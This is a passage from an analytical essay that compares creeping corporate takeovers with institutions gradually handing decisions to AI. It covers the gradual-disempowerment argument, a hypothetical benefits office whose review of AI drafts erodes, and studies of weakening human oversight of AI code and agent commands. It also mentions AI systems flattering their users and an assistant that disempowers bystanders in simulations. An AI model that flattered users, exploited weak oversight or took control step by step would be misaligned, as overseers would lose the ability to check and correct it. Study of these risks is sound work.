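| Britain now | 30% | None | Impossible by purchases without a bid |

The figures for Hong Kong, China and Singapore come from Varottil and Wan, writing in 2021. Australia, unlike the rest, has no mandatory bid. *Exceptions to the 20% rule*, by the law firm Allens, explains that an investor there may go above 20 per cent only by certain routes, including a takeover bid, a vote in which neither the buyer nor the sellers take part, and creeping from a starting point above 19 per cent.

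India's allowance is generous but has limits that the table does not show. SEBI, India's securities regulator, counts gross purchases under its *Substantial Acquisition of Shares and Takeovers Regulations, 2011* (as amended to December 2025). An investor who buys 5 per cent, sells 3 and buys 3 again has therefore used 8 points of the allowance and must make an offer. India also applies a factual test of control, so an investor could stay within the yearly allowance and still have to make an offer.

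Countries may have good reason to treat creeping differently. Christophe Clerc and others, in an assessment of European takeover rules cited by Da Silva Rosa and colleagues, point out that large shareholders are common in France and Greece, where the law allows creeping. Power in those companies is already concentrated, so a few more percentage points change little. In Britain and Ireland, where shares are more widely spread, a small increase in a shareholder's stake can be enough to transfer control.

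An agency could adopt a similar allowance for AI, letting the share of decisions that AI proposes rise by no more than five percentage points a year. That would give officials time to notice problems. But the share could still rise from 25 to 75 per cent in ten years, and officials who reviewed it annually would see only a permitted increase each time.

### Emerson and Astec

Britain abolished its allowance because of a dispute over Astec, a maker of power supplies. The American company Emerson Electric had built up its stake in Astec over several years. In 1997 it "quietly lifted its holding above 50 per cent", as The Independent put it, and assured everyone that nothing had changed. In January 1998 Emerson told the remaining shareholders that it would offer them 111p a share, the market price. If they refused, it would remove three independent directors, according to Willcock (1998), in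 *People & Business*. Tech Monitor reported that Emerson then used its 51 per cent of the votes at a shareholders' meeting to replace the three directors with its own nominees.

In a court petition, a group of investment institutions accused Emerson of depressing Astec's share price so that the other shareholders would accept the offer, according to The Independent's *Emerson accused of trying to depress Astec's share price*. The High Court struck out their claim of unfair treatment. Emerson eventually bought out the minority in a bid that Astec's independent directors recommended, and The Independent estimated that the institutions ended up about £40 million worse off.

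A source at the Takeover Panel told The Lawyer's *Emerson's Astec bid prompts plan to ban 'creeping' takeovers* that complaints from minority shareholders had led directly to the proposal to end the allowance. The Panel removed it in August 1998. The Independent's *Loophole closed* (1998) described the allowance as a way to gain a majority without making an offer to all shareholders. Varottil and Wan add that it had helped controlling shareholders extract benefits for themselves and had hindered better offers from outsiders.

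The Astec case is weaker evidence against the British allowance than it looks. Da Silva Rosa and colleagues write that Emerson used the creeping provision to take control, but The Lawyer points out that the Code did not apply to Astec, because the company was based in Hong Kong. Had it applied, Emerson would have needed two decades to go from 30 to 50 per cent at one percentage point a year. The case is better evidence of what can happen after a majority has changed hands. Emerson's assurance that nothing had changed may have seemed true at the time, because the effect of its majority became obvious only when the other shareholders wanted something different. An agency could similarly lose control to an AI system and find out only when a new minister asks for different decisions and the staff can no longer produce them without the system.

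### What creeping looked like in Australia

Da Silva Rosa and colleagues provide much broader evidence, drawn from about 50,000 Australian notices from April 2003 to April 2013. Large shareholders must file a notice whenever their stake changes by a percentage point or more, and they typically state in it which exception to the 20 per cent ceiling they relied on. The researchers selected the purchases that relied on the creeping exception, leaving out cases where the notice was incomplete or another exception might have applied.

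They found 242 creeping acquisitions, compared with 607 successful takeovers and schemes of arrangement (takeovers that a court approves). The true number was probably higher, because they dropped most cases in which the investor's stake changed by less than a percentage point at a time. Creeping became more common when takeovers became rarer. At the height of the financial crisis, in 2008 and 2009, there were 32 creeping acquisitions and 39 successful takeovers and schemes, which suggests that some investors were creeping as a substitute for making a takeover bid.

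Most of the acquisitions were small and slow. The median investor gained 3 per cent of the votes, at about 1.5 points every six months, half the permitted rate. The largest gain was 19.8 points, over about three and a half years. The companies were small too, with a median market value of 35 million Australian dollars, compared with 109 million for companies in takeovers and schemes. About 65 per cent of the investors already had a seat on the company's board, and another 14 per cent got one during or after their purchases.

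The researchers found "no pressing reason" to change the rule on grounds of fairness or efficiency. Australian takeover law aims to let shareholders know who is acquiring a large stake, give them time and information to respond, and give them a reasonable and equal opportunity to share in any benefits. The researchers considered slow purchases made mostly on the open market largely consistent with those aims. They also argued that creeping acquirers make shares easier to sell, especially in a falling market, but noted that nobody had studied how a ban would affect this.

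Some of their own findings make the conclusion less secure. The researchers suggest that investors buy slowly to avoid alerting the market and pushing up the price. In 29 per cent of cases, investors made at least some of the purchases off the market, where most shareholders might not hear of them until afterwards. The median gain of 3 points is also weak evidence of whether control changed hands. Among acquisitions that had probably finished, the median final stake was 27.9 per cent. The researchers cite an earlier survey of 100 widely held Australian companies, where an average of only 44 per cent of shares were voted in elections of directors. At that turnout, even 25 per cent is a comfortable majority of the votes cast, so many of these investors may have had control before they began to creep.

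The study also did not measure what happened to the other shareholders afterwards. It examined how openly and quickly investors bought, whereas the Australian regulator worried about what they paid. The businessman James Packer raised his stake in the gaming company Crown from 37 per cent in 2009 to 50 per cent in 2012. Greg Medcraft, who chaired the regulator, then complained about investors who sought control "aggressively" but paid the other shareholders no premium.

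Da Silva Rosa and colleagues doubted that 13 points in three years was aggressive, since Packer could have done it in little more than two at the maximum rate. They also noted that shareholders are legally entitled to an equal opportunity to benefit, not to a premium. They found it ironic that people call for a ban after a well-known investor has moved slowly and openly, which is how the law is meant to make investors behave.

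Both sides have a point, because a small shareholder can see a stake grow without being able to stop it. Each shareholder may prefer that nobody sells to the creeping investor, yet sell anyway for fear that the others will. Australia's Treasury added that shareholders don't know how large a stake the investor ultimately wants. The researchers reply that the investor may not know either. The same is probably common with AI. An agency that tries out a drafting tool on simple appeals may have no plan to extend it to difficult ones, so even an honest answer about its intentions would reveal nothing.

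### Gaining control without buying anything

A shareholder's percentage can also rise because the total number of shares falls. If a company buys back and cancels 10 of its 100 shares, a shareholder who has 28 and neither buys nor sells goes from 28 per cent to 28 out of 90, or 31.1 per cent, which is enough to cross the threshold in Britain.

When a company buys back shares, the Code treats the resulting increase in a shareholder's percentage as if the shareholder had bought shares, but it also takes into account whether the shareholder was responsible for the increase. The Takeover Panel's *Dual Class Share Structures, IPOs and Share Buybacks* (2025) sets out the current rules, in force since 4 February 2026. Directors, and anyone with a representative on the board, need a vote of the independent shareholders before the buyback to avoid the duty to bid. Other shareholders are "innocent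 bystanders", and the Panel normally excuses them without a vote because they did not take the decision. A bystander loses this protection by buying shares when there was reason to believe that a specific buyback was coming. Knowing that the company had a general authority to buy back shares, which many companies renew every year, is not enough to lose it.

Most of this was already the Panel's approach. The main addition for bystanders is that the company, when it announces the buyback, must state the highest percentage the bystander could reach if the company carried out the whole programme and bought none of the bystander's shares. In the example, it would have to announce 31.1 per cent before cancelling any shares. At that level, the bystander would be in the band between 30 and 50 per cent, where buying even one more share normally means bidding for the whole company.

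India is stricter than Britain, which lets an innocent shareholder keep the extra voting power that results from a buyback. If a buyback takes a shareholder past India's 25 per cent threshold, the shareholder must either make an offer or sell enough shares to get back below 25 per cent within ninety days of the buyback closing.

The same thing can happen with AI when people leave. An agency might decide 10,000 cases a year, with AI proposing the decision in 2,800 and officials handling the other 7,200 alone. If some officials resign and the agency does not replace them, the rest may manage only 6,200. AI still proposes 2,800 decisions, but its share rises from 28 to 31.1 per cent. If some of those who left used to review the AI's proposals, the catch rate may also fall, say from 70 to 50 per cent. The unchecked share would then rise from 8.4 to about 15.6 per cent. A rule that applied only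 to new AI systems would not cover this change, because the agency has bought no software and signed no contract.

Britain's exemption for bystanders would be a poor model. The software did not cause the resignations and the vendor probably didn't either, so the exemption would cover nearly every case, even though the agency would depend on the system as much as if it had planned to. India's approach fits better because it would give the agency a fixed period to hire more people or use the system less. Under a version of the British disclosure requirement, an agency planning to cut staff could also publish the highest share of decisions that AI would propose if all the cuts went ahead.

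Some departures are predictable, and the Panel has a rule for a similar situation. In its example, a company's founder has 6 special shares with ten votes each, and other people have 40 ordinary shares with one vote each. An investor with 15 of the ordinary shares has 15 of the 100 votes. If the founder's shares become ordinary ones, the total falls to 46 votes and the investor's share rises to about 33 per cent. The Panel will normally excuse the investor if this happens because the founder dies or resigns unexpectedly. It will not normally do so if the special votes expired on a date fixed in advance, unless the company disclosed the investor's maximum percentage when it first listed its shares. An agency can also usually see retirements coming, and could work out years ahead how far they would raise AI's share of its decisions if it hired nobody new.

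## Why institutions hand decisions to AI step by step

An investor who creeps towards control of a company usually wants influence over it. A drafting tool wants nothing, so if an agency keeps extending its use, the reason must lie in the agency and the pressures on it. Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of those pressures, in an argument with six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
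2. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
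5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps for good.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas supply because customers can pay for it. Most customers get that money by working. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for labour about 60 per cent. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

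Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and those people can refuse to cooperate. Suppose a minister secretly wants a benefits office to reject every appeal from a town that voted for the opposition. Dozens of officials would have to comply, and any of them could object or call a journalist. If software wrote the rulings and nobody read them closely, one person could do it by changing the settings. People's explicit influence would weaken too, because a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and voters cannot easily judge laws that they need AI to understand.

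### The comparison with oil states

No state has yet run on AI, so Kulveit and colleagues look to rentier states, whose governments live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers, so citizens take less part in politics. Rulers can also use the outside income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Many other states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

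Suppose a government collects $80 billion of its $100 billion revenue from taxes on people's earnings. A policy that cuts earnings by a tenth costs the government about $8 billion. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supply all the revenue except $10 billion from taxes on earnings, the same policy costs about $1 billion. The government may still care about its citizens, but it has lost most of its financial reason to care.

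Oil income does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But oil states still need human police and clerks, and a government with capable enough AI might not. The comparison therefore makes the argument plausible but does not show how likely the outcome is.

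### Pressures to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures in the economy. The most familiar is competition, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. Another is that firms can expand AI much faster than a human workforce, since training an expert takes years and copying software takes only computing power. This makes oversight harder because an agency can double the number of drafts in a week but cannot double the number of people able to check them.

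Gaps in regulation also push institutions toward AI. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules for human workers, but they face few comparable costs when they use AI. The European Union and China already had binding rules on AI by January 2025, so Kulveit and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that month that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum". But such rules mostly govern what AI may do, and do little to remove its cost advantage over human workers.

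"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the remaining pressure anticipatory disinvestment. It can begin before AI is any good at a job. If people expect AI to take over the writing of legal rulings, fewer of them will train for it and employers will spend less on teaching it. A few years later, an agency that issues rulings cannot find enough trained people, and buying an AI tool looks like the only option.

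Governments also delegate to AI because they fear falling behind other countries and want cheaper, more consistent administration. Rulers may also find it attractive to have AI officials that do not take bribes, build up their own power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. But everyone else loses a safeguard when officials no longer refuse orders on those grounds.

Institutions that adopt AI early are likely to be pleased with the results. In a profile of the problem, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines financial firms and politicians using AI to outperform their rivals, which encourages the rivals to adopt it too. Later in the scenario, a company's board tries to go against its AI's advice and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. The board can still overrule the AI, but investors punish the board for doing so.

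### How the economy, culture and the state affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can do harm as well as help correct a system that goes wrong. A government can regulate an industry, for example, and public opinion can move a government. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

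Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could weaken this cultural safeguard. They could also spread the idea that handing more decisions to AI is modern and sensible, which would make it easier for companies and governments to do so.

Attempts to fix the problem can move it somewhere else. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. The income keeps people out of poverty, but they now depend on a government that has stopped depending on them. Or suppose the government protects people from manipulative AI content by deciding what content can be shared. It then has more power over what citizens can say about it.

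Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get even food or energy, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of what happens. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice in ordinary economic statistics because it could look like prosperity.

This part of the argument shows that harm can spread from one system to another, but not that it usually will. Courts, newspapers and elections have also spread corrections, and Kulveit and colleagues give no way to tell which effect would be stronger.

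### One office, four changes

A hypothetical benefits office shows how such pressures could build up inside a single institution. Its twelve officials each have 1,500 hours a year to decide appeals. A ruling takes an hour to write, so together they decide 18,000 appeals a year. The office then buys a tool that drafts every ruling and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. In this example, officials catch 70 per cent of the tool's errors if they spend 30 minutes on each draft, 50 per cent if they spend 20 minutes, and 25 per cent if they spend 10.

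| Change | Officials | Appeals a year | Minutes per appeal | Wrong rulings issued | Unchecked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool drafts all rulings, and appeals double | 12 | 36,000 | 30 | 216 | 30% |
| The office cuts a third of its posts | 8 | 36,000 | 20 | 360 | 50% |
| Appeals double again | 8 | 72,000 | 10 | 1,080 | 75% |
| Officials stop reviewing the simpler half | 8 | 72,000 | 20 for the harder half | 1,080 | 75% |

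Each of these changes is reasonable. The tool shortens the wait for a ruling, so more people think an appeal is worth making. The finance ministry sees that each official now handles twice as many appeals and asks for savings. Then claimants start using AI to write their appeals, and the number doubles again.

By then, giving up half the reviews costs nothing in accuracy. With 10 minutes per draft, officials catch 360 of the tool's 1,440 errors. If they skip the simpler half of the appeals, they have 20 minutes for each of the others and catch half of the 720 errors there, which is also 360. The office has stopped checking 36,000 rulings a year without issuing a single extra wrong one. (If the harder appeals contain more than half of the errors, it even issues fewer.)

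Giving up review of the simpler half of appeals did little harm only because review had already become weak. When the office still had twelve officials and 36,000 appeals, it would have had good reason to reject the idea. Skipping the simpler half would have left an hour for each of the others. Even if officials had then caught 80 per cent of the errors in those appeals, they would have caught 288 errors instead of 504, and wrong rulings would have doubled from 216 to 432.

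Individual officials have similar incentives. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, points out that approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it, so it becomes rational to rely on the draft. Habit adds to this reliance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without looking further, and warns that organisations may keep people in the process merely to take the blame.

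Niu's historical examples show that delegation can gradually shift control even without computers. After a rebellion in the eighth century, China's Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used court eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent, although his formal authority had not changed. An agency that lets software sort its files gives that software similar influence.

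The benefits office could have stopped at any point. If it had kept its twelve officials and 18,000 appeals, the officials would have had a full hour to review each draft. Review weakened because the office used the time it saved to take on more appeals and employ fewer people. But few managers can defend spare hours in a budget, especially when people are waiting for rulings.

### Why reasonable steps can add up to a bad result

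Each manager in the example compares a proposal with the office as it is that year, not as it was before it bought the tool. Between the first row of the table and the last, the proportion of wrong rulings rises from about 1 in 167 to 1 in 67, and half of all rulings lose their human reviewer. Nobody asks the minister to approve the whole change. A minister who saw both rows side by side might refuse it, or might accept it because twice as many people now get a ruling.

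Competition can push institutions to hand decisions to AI even when they all foresee that they will end up worse off. Suppose two insurers each earn £10 million a year while people check their AI's decisions on claims. An insurer that drops the checks saves £1 million. If its rival keeps them, it can also cut prices and take £2 million of profit from the rival. But each time an insurer drops the checks, customers trust insurance less, which lowers each insurer's profit by £1.5 million. An insurer that drops the checks alone therefore earns £11.5 million and leaves its rival with £6.5 million. If both drop them, each earns £8 million, which is £2 million less than at the start but more than the £6.5 million it would earn by being the only one to keep them. Each insurer therefore earns more by dropping the checks, whatever the other does.

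Insurers could escape this trap if a regulator required the checks. Chin and colleagues note that humanity as a whole has no such authority, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. In the past, the variety of those institutions offered some protection because they did not all fail in the same way at once. That protection would shrink if many of them delegated to the same few AI systems.

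Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes another mechanism, within government. Visible crises draw money and staff away from long-term work such as forecasting and prevention. As experts in that work leave or move to emergency duties, the institution becomes less able to judge for itself and delegates more to AI. In the benefits office, a wave of appeals after a factory closure would seem more urgent than an audit of last year's rulings.

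In Sahoo's simulation of this process, people's capacity to govern fell too low to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as ways to contest decisions. These results follow from the feedbacks Sahoo built into the model, so they are not a forecast. The mechanism is plausible even without these figures, since governments neglected prevention long before AI.

A bad result need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the transfer of authority, the erosion of people's influence and the loss of any realistic way to restore it, and requires separate evidence for each stage. Evidence that people have little influence now, or have failed to recover it by some date, does not show that they will never recover it. The benefits office at the end of the table has plainly transferred authority and weakened its officials' influence, but it might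 still be able to reverse both.

### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, while real societies also have feedback that counters this, because people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural protesters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI in its industry and demanded protective rules. Jedlička adds that many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

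Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. For instance, the European Union's tradition of regulation and workers' rights may soften the shock of job losses, and China's Communist Party can control how companies use the technology. Predictions can also be self-defeating, because if enough people believe that AI is about to take control, they may stop it first. Jedlička calls this kind of social upheaval a "social singularity".

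The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether the economy, culture and the state could correct one another, and argue that this may backfire. But they say little about unions, parties or mass movements. When they discuss revolt, they mainly suggest that a government with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. That may be true of a future police state, but it does not explain why voters in today's democracies would fail to act much earlier.

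Resistance has a mixed historical record. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His argument is a reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed.

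Resistance also depends on people having something to complain about, so it protects better against bad service than against a loss of control. In the benefits office, wrong rulings rise fivefold, from 216 to 1,080, so claimants would probably complain and a newspaper might investigate. But if the tool's error rate fell to 0.2 per cent over the same period, the office would issue only 108 wrong rulings, half as many as at the start. Claimants would have no reason to protest, although the unchecked share would still have risen to 75 per cent.

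Even when AI serves people badly, the public may not find out. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and its administration more digital, after adjusting for the growth of AI in each country. Niu suggests that such governments deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. These governments may also have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

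### If AI systems serve people faithfully

Some researchers accept much of this account but think the danger is small if AI systems do what people want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that even if AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who own companies and other capital. Their AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. People would still decide what culture to pay for. Political leaders would have truthful AI assistants to warn them if they were about to lose power, and strong reasons to listen.

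The post therefore argues that power will probably end up with a small group of people, and that it is hard to see how that group would lose it too. Its rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Other researchers' views differ enormously. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements.

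The post also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a capable system that shared their aims might get them more of what they want, which would increase their control. A slow process also leaves time to respond, possibly with help from AI. These are good reasons not to treat every delegation as a loss. But the benefits office also had time to respond, and it used each saving to hand over more decisions.

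The prediction that a few people will keep power is little reassurance to everyone else, because claimants and voters lose influence over the benefits office whether control passes to the vendor's executives or to nobody in particular. The post's position is closer to that of Kulveit's group than it first appears, since both include the possibility that states will stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need.

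Kulveit replied in a comment on the post that the answer depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's systems serve the government as an institution, the people at the top may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. Kulveit also doubted that holding formal power means keeping real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer has the large say he had centuries ago in what taxes to collect and how to spend the money.

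Another reader objected that British kings did not lose power smoothly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, and monarchs peacefully gave up most of their remaining powers only after more revolutions abroad. On this reading, the monarchy's history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender, which supports Jedlička's view that large transfers of power usually involve conflict.

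The post suggests that leaders who are losing influence might not change the AI's goals because they might never get the warning. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies may not want to sell systems that criticise their actions. If governments and the companies then relied on the same flattering systems, no one would hear the bad news. The writer found this "more convincing than I expected", but still considered it a minor threat because employees would want truthful systems for their own use.

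An AI system can also reduce one person's power by faithfully helping another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simple simulated worlds containing a user, an AI assistant and a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, the bystander lost power in 96 per cent of the worlds. When it instead tried to increase the user's general ability to act, this happened in 27 per cent. These simulations are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in a real agency, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the assistant's objective matters a lot. A drafting tool that faithfully helped the benefits office clear its backlog could leave claimants with less say.

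### Whether people will keep supervising

A different objection is that AI will spread like earlier technologies. On this view, often called "AI as normal technology", people's jobs will shift towards deciding what AI should do and checking the results. The last row of the table would then show a sensible division of labour, with software handling routine appeals and officials concentrating on the difficult ones.

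*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which one person had AI agents write the code and do much of the technical review. She did not check the code line by line, but she decided which of the agents' lessons the project would keep and which changes would go into the live system, and she kept the live data out of the agents' reach. To do this, she had to know what each automated review had covered and what its result could prove.

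This is good evidence that someone can delegate most of the work and still control the decisions that matter most, but weaker evidence about large institutions. That is because she could decide how carefully to check a change, whereas the officials in the benefits office have a quota and a budget that other people set.

The office could still copy her approach. Officials could keep every decision about the rules and, instead of skimming 72,000 drafts, spend an hour on each of 720 chosen at random. That would take 720 of their 12,000 hours and leave the rest for difficult appeals. They would miss most errors but would have a fair chance of noticing if the tool became much less accurate. The finance ministry might then ask whether 500 audits would be enough, for the same reasons that it cut the officials' posts.

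## How much has been delegated so far

A real software company has gone through something similar to the hypothetical benefits office. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

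### A company that doubled its output

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers each made about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. Total output rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing it grew by only 50 per cent.

AI tools took over much of the reviewing. They reviewed about 19 per cent of pull requests before the change and 84 per cent after it, while the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that people commented on also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these percentages to the growth in output, starting from 100 pull requests.

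| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The reviewers did not slack off, since they commented on more pull requests than before. But the number that nobody looked at grew ninefold.

So far, the company's cut in human review seems to have done no visible harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew slightly more comments. If human review had been catching many serious errors, a cut this large would probably have had a noticeable effect.

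Damage to the code might still show up later. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices that it has gone wrong, so counting reversals misses hidden defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The researchers say they can rule out neither. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending on it. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI increased each developer's output by about 46 per cent. This estimate leaves out anything that affected all developers in the same month, including the release of better AI models.

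Nobody planted errors to test the reviewers, so the share of the company's work that was written by AI and not checked is uncertain. If reviewers caught every mistake in the work they looked at, the share would be about 29 per cent, because AI wrote 90 per cent of the work and 32 per cent of that had no human review. If only the reviewers who commented actually checked the work, it would be at least 71 per cent. Reviewers could reject any pull request that reached them, but late in the study the company began to let AI review and approve some changes with no person involved. Managers could withdraw that permission, but people could not overrule individual decisions they had not seen.

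Public code shows a milder version of the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of pull requests carried traces of AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the others throughout, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very productive people cause it. The review rate for "fleet operators", who run many AI agents at once, fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, before such agents were in use.

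### Letting an agent act

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on the user's computer while it works. For a long time, its default setting required the user's permission for each command. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure has the usual weakness of an override rate, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But Anthropic also had a research firm carry out what amounts to a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

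The test may understate how well people would do at work. The testers were not using their own computers or code, so they had nothing to lose. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reached the later requests, since people who click through quickly get to the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing manual approval. Even if the true catch rate were three times the measured rate, users would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

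The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed. A plan is short, arrives once and concerns what the user wants done, whereas permission requests come by the dozen and often concern technical details. Rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a small change, so the figure doesn't prove that users reviewed the plans carefully. But it suggests that people will keep deciding on the larger question after they have stopped paying attention to the small ones. Chin and colleagues' point about levels of control applies here, because a user can lose control of the steps and keep control of the goal, as long as no single step does serious damage.

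Many users had stopped answering approval requests, and by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. In August Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so that software now decides which commands to block. Users can switch back to manual approval, and a company's administrators can turn the automatic mode off. But someone who had never touched the settings delegated more in September than in July without deciding to, just as a shareholder's percentage can rise when the company buys back shares.

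An earlier Anthropic study examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, where a turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as interrupting when something seems unusual.

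The optimistic reading is that experienced users have replaced a formality with real supervision, which may well be true of programmers who watch the screen. But interruptions only measure how often people step in, and nobody knows how often they should have. The experienced group may also have been more trusting from the start, because people who disliked the tool stopped using it long before their 750th session.

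The median turn in these sessions took about 45 seconds, and only the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The study, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), concluded that users gave models less freedom than the models could handle. That counts against the idea that people delegate as much as the technology allows, at least as of early 2026, before the default changed.

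### Doctors and civil servants

Trained professionals checking work in their own field also miss many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were about 80 and 20 per cent, so experience gave substantial but incomplete protection against wrong suggestions.

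Training in using AI does not seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had all taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the rest. The trial was small, but the planted errors clearly lowered the doctors' scores.

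The evidence on officials is more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that compared how far people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. The experiments found no sign that people trusted the algorithm more. The last one involved more than a thousand civil servants, who may have been unusually wary because it took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm used in Dutch childcare benefits. The experiments also don't show whether officials are good at spotting bad advice from either source.

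In all of these studies the person made the final decision and could overrule the AI without penalty. The researchers also had the AI err much more often than a tool that anyone would buy. Nevada's referees, with a backlog of appeals and a tool that is usually right, would have less time to look for errors and less reason to expect them.

### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for their own work. At Google, AI generated 25 per cent of new code in October 2024 and 75 per cent by 2026, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Anthropic the share is over 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

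These percentages show who types the code, which is a poor guide to who decides what the code does. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a more useful figure in October 2026. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, while the other 12 per cent or so needed no such help. "Steer" could cover anything from designing the change to typing a one-line request, so the 88 per cent may include both changes that people controlled closely and changes they barely controlled.

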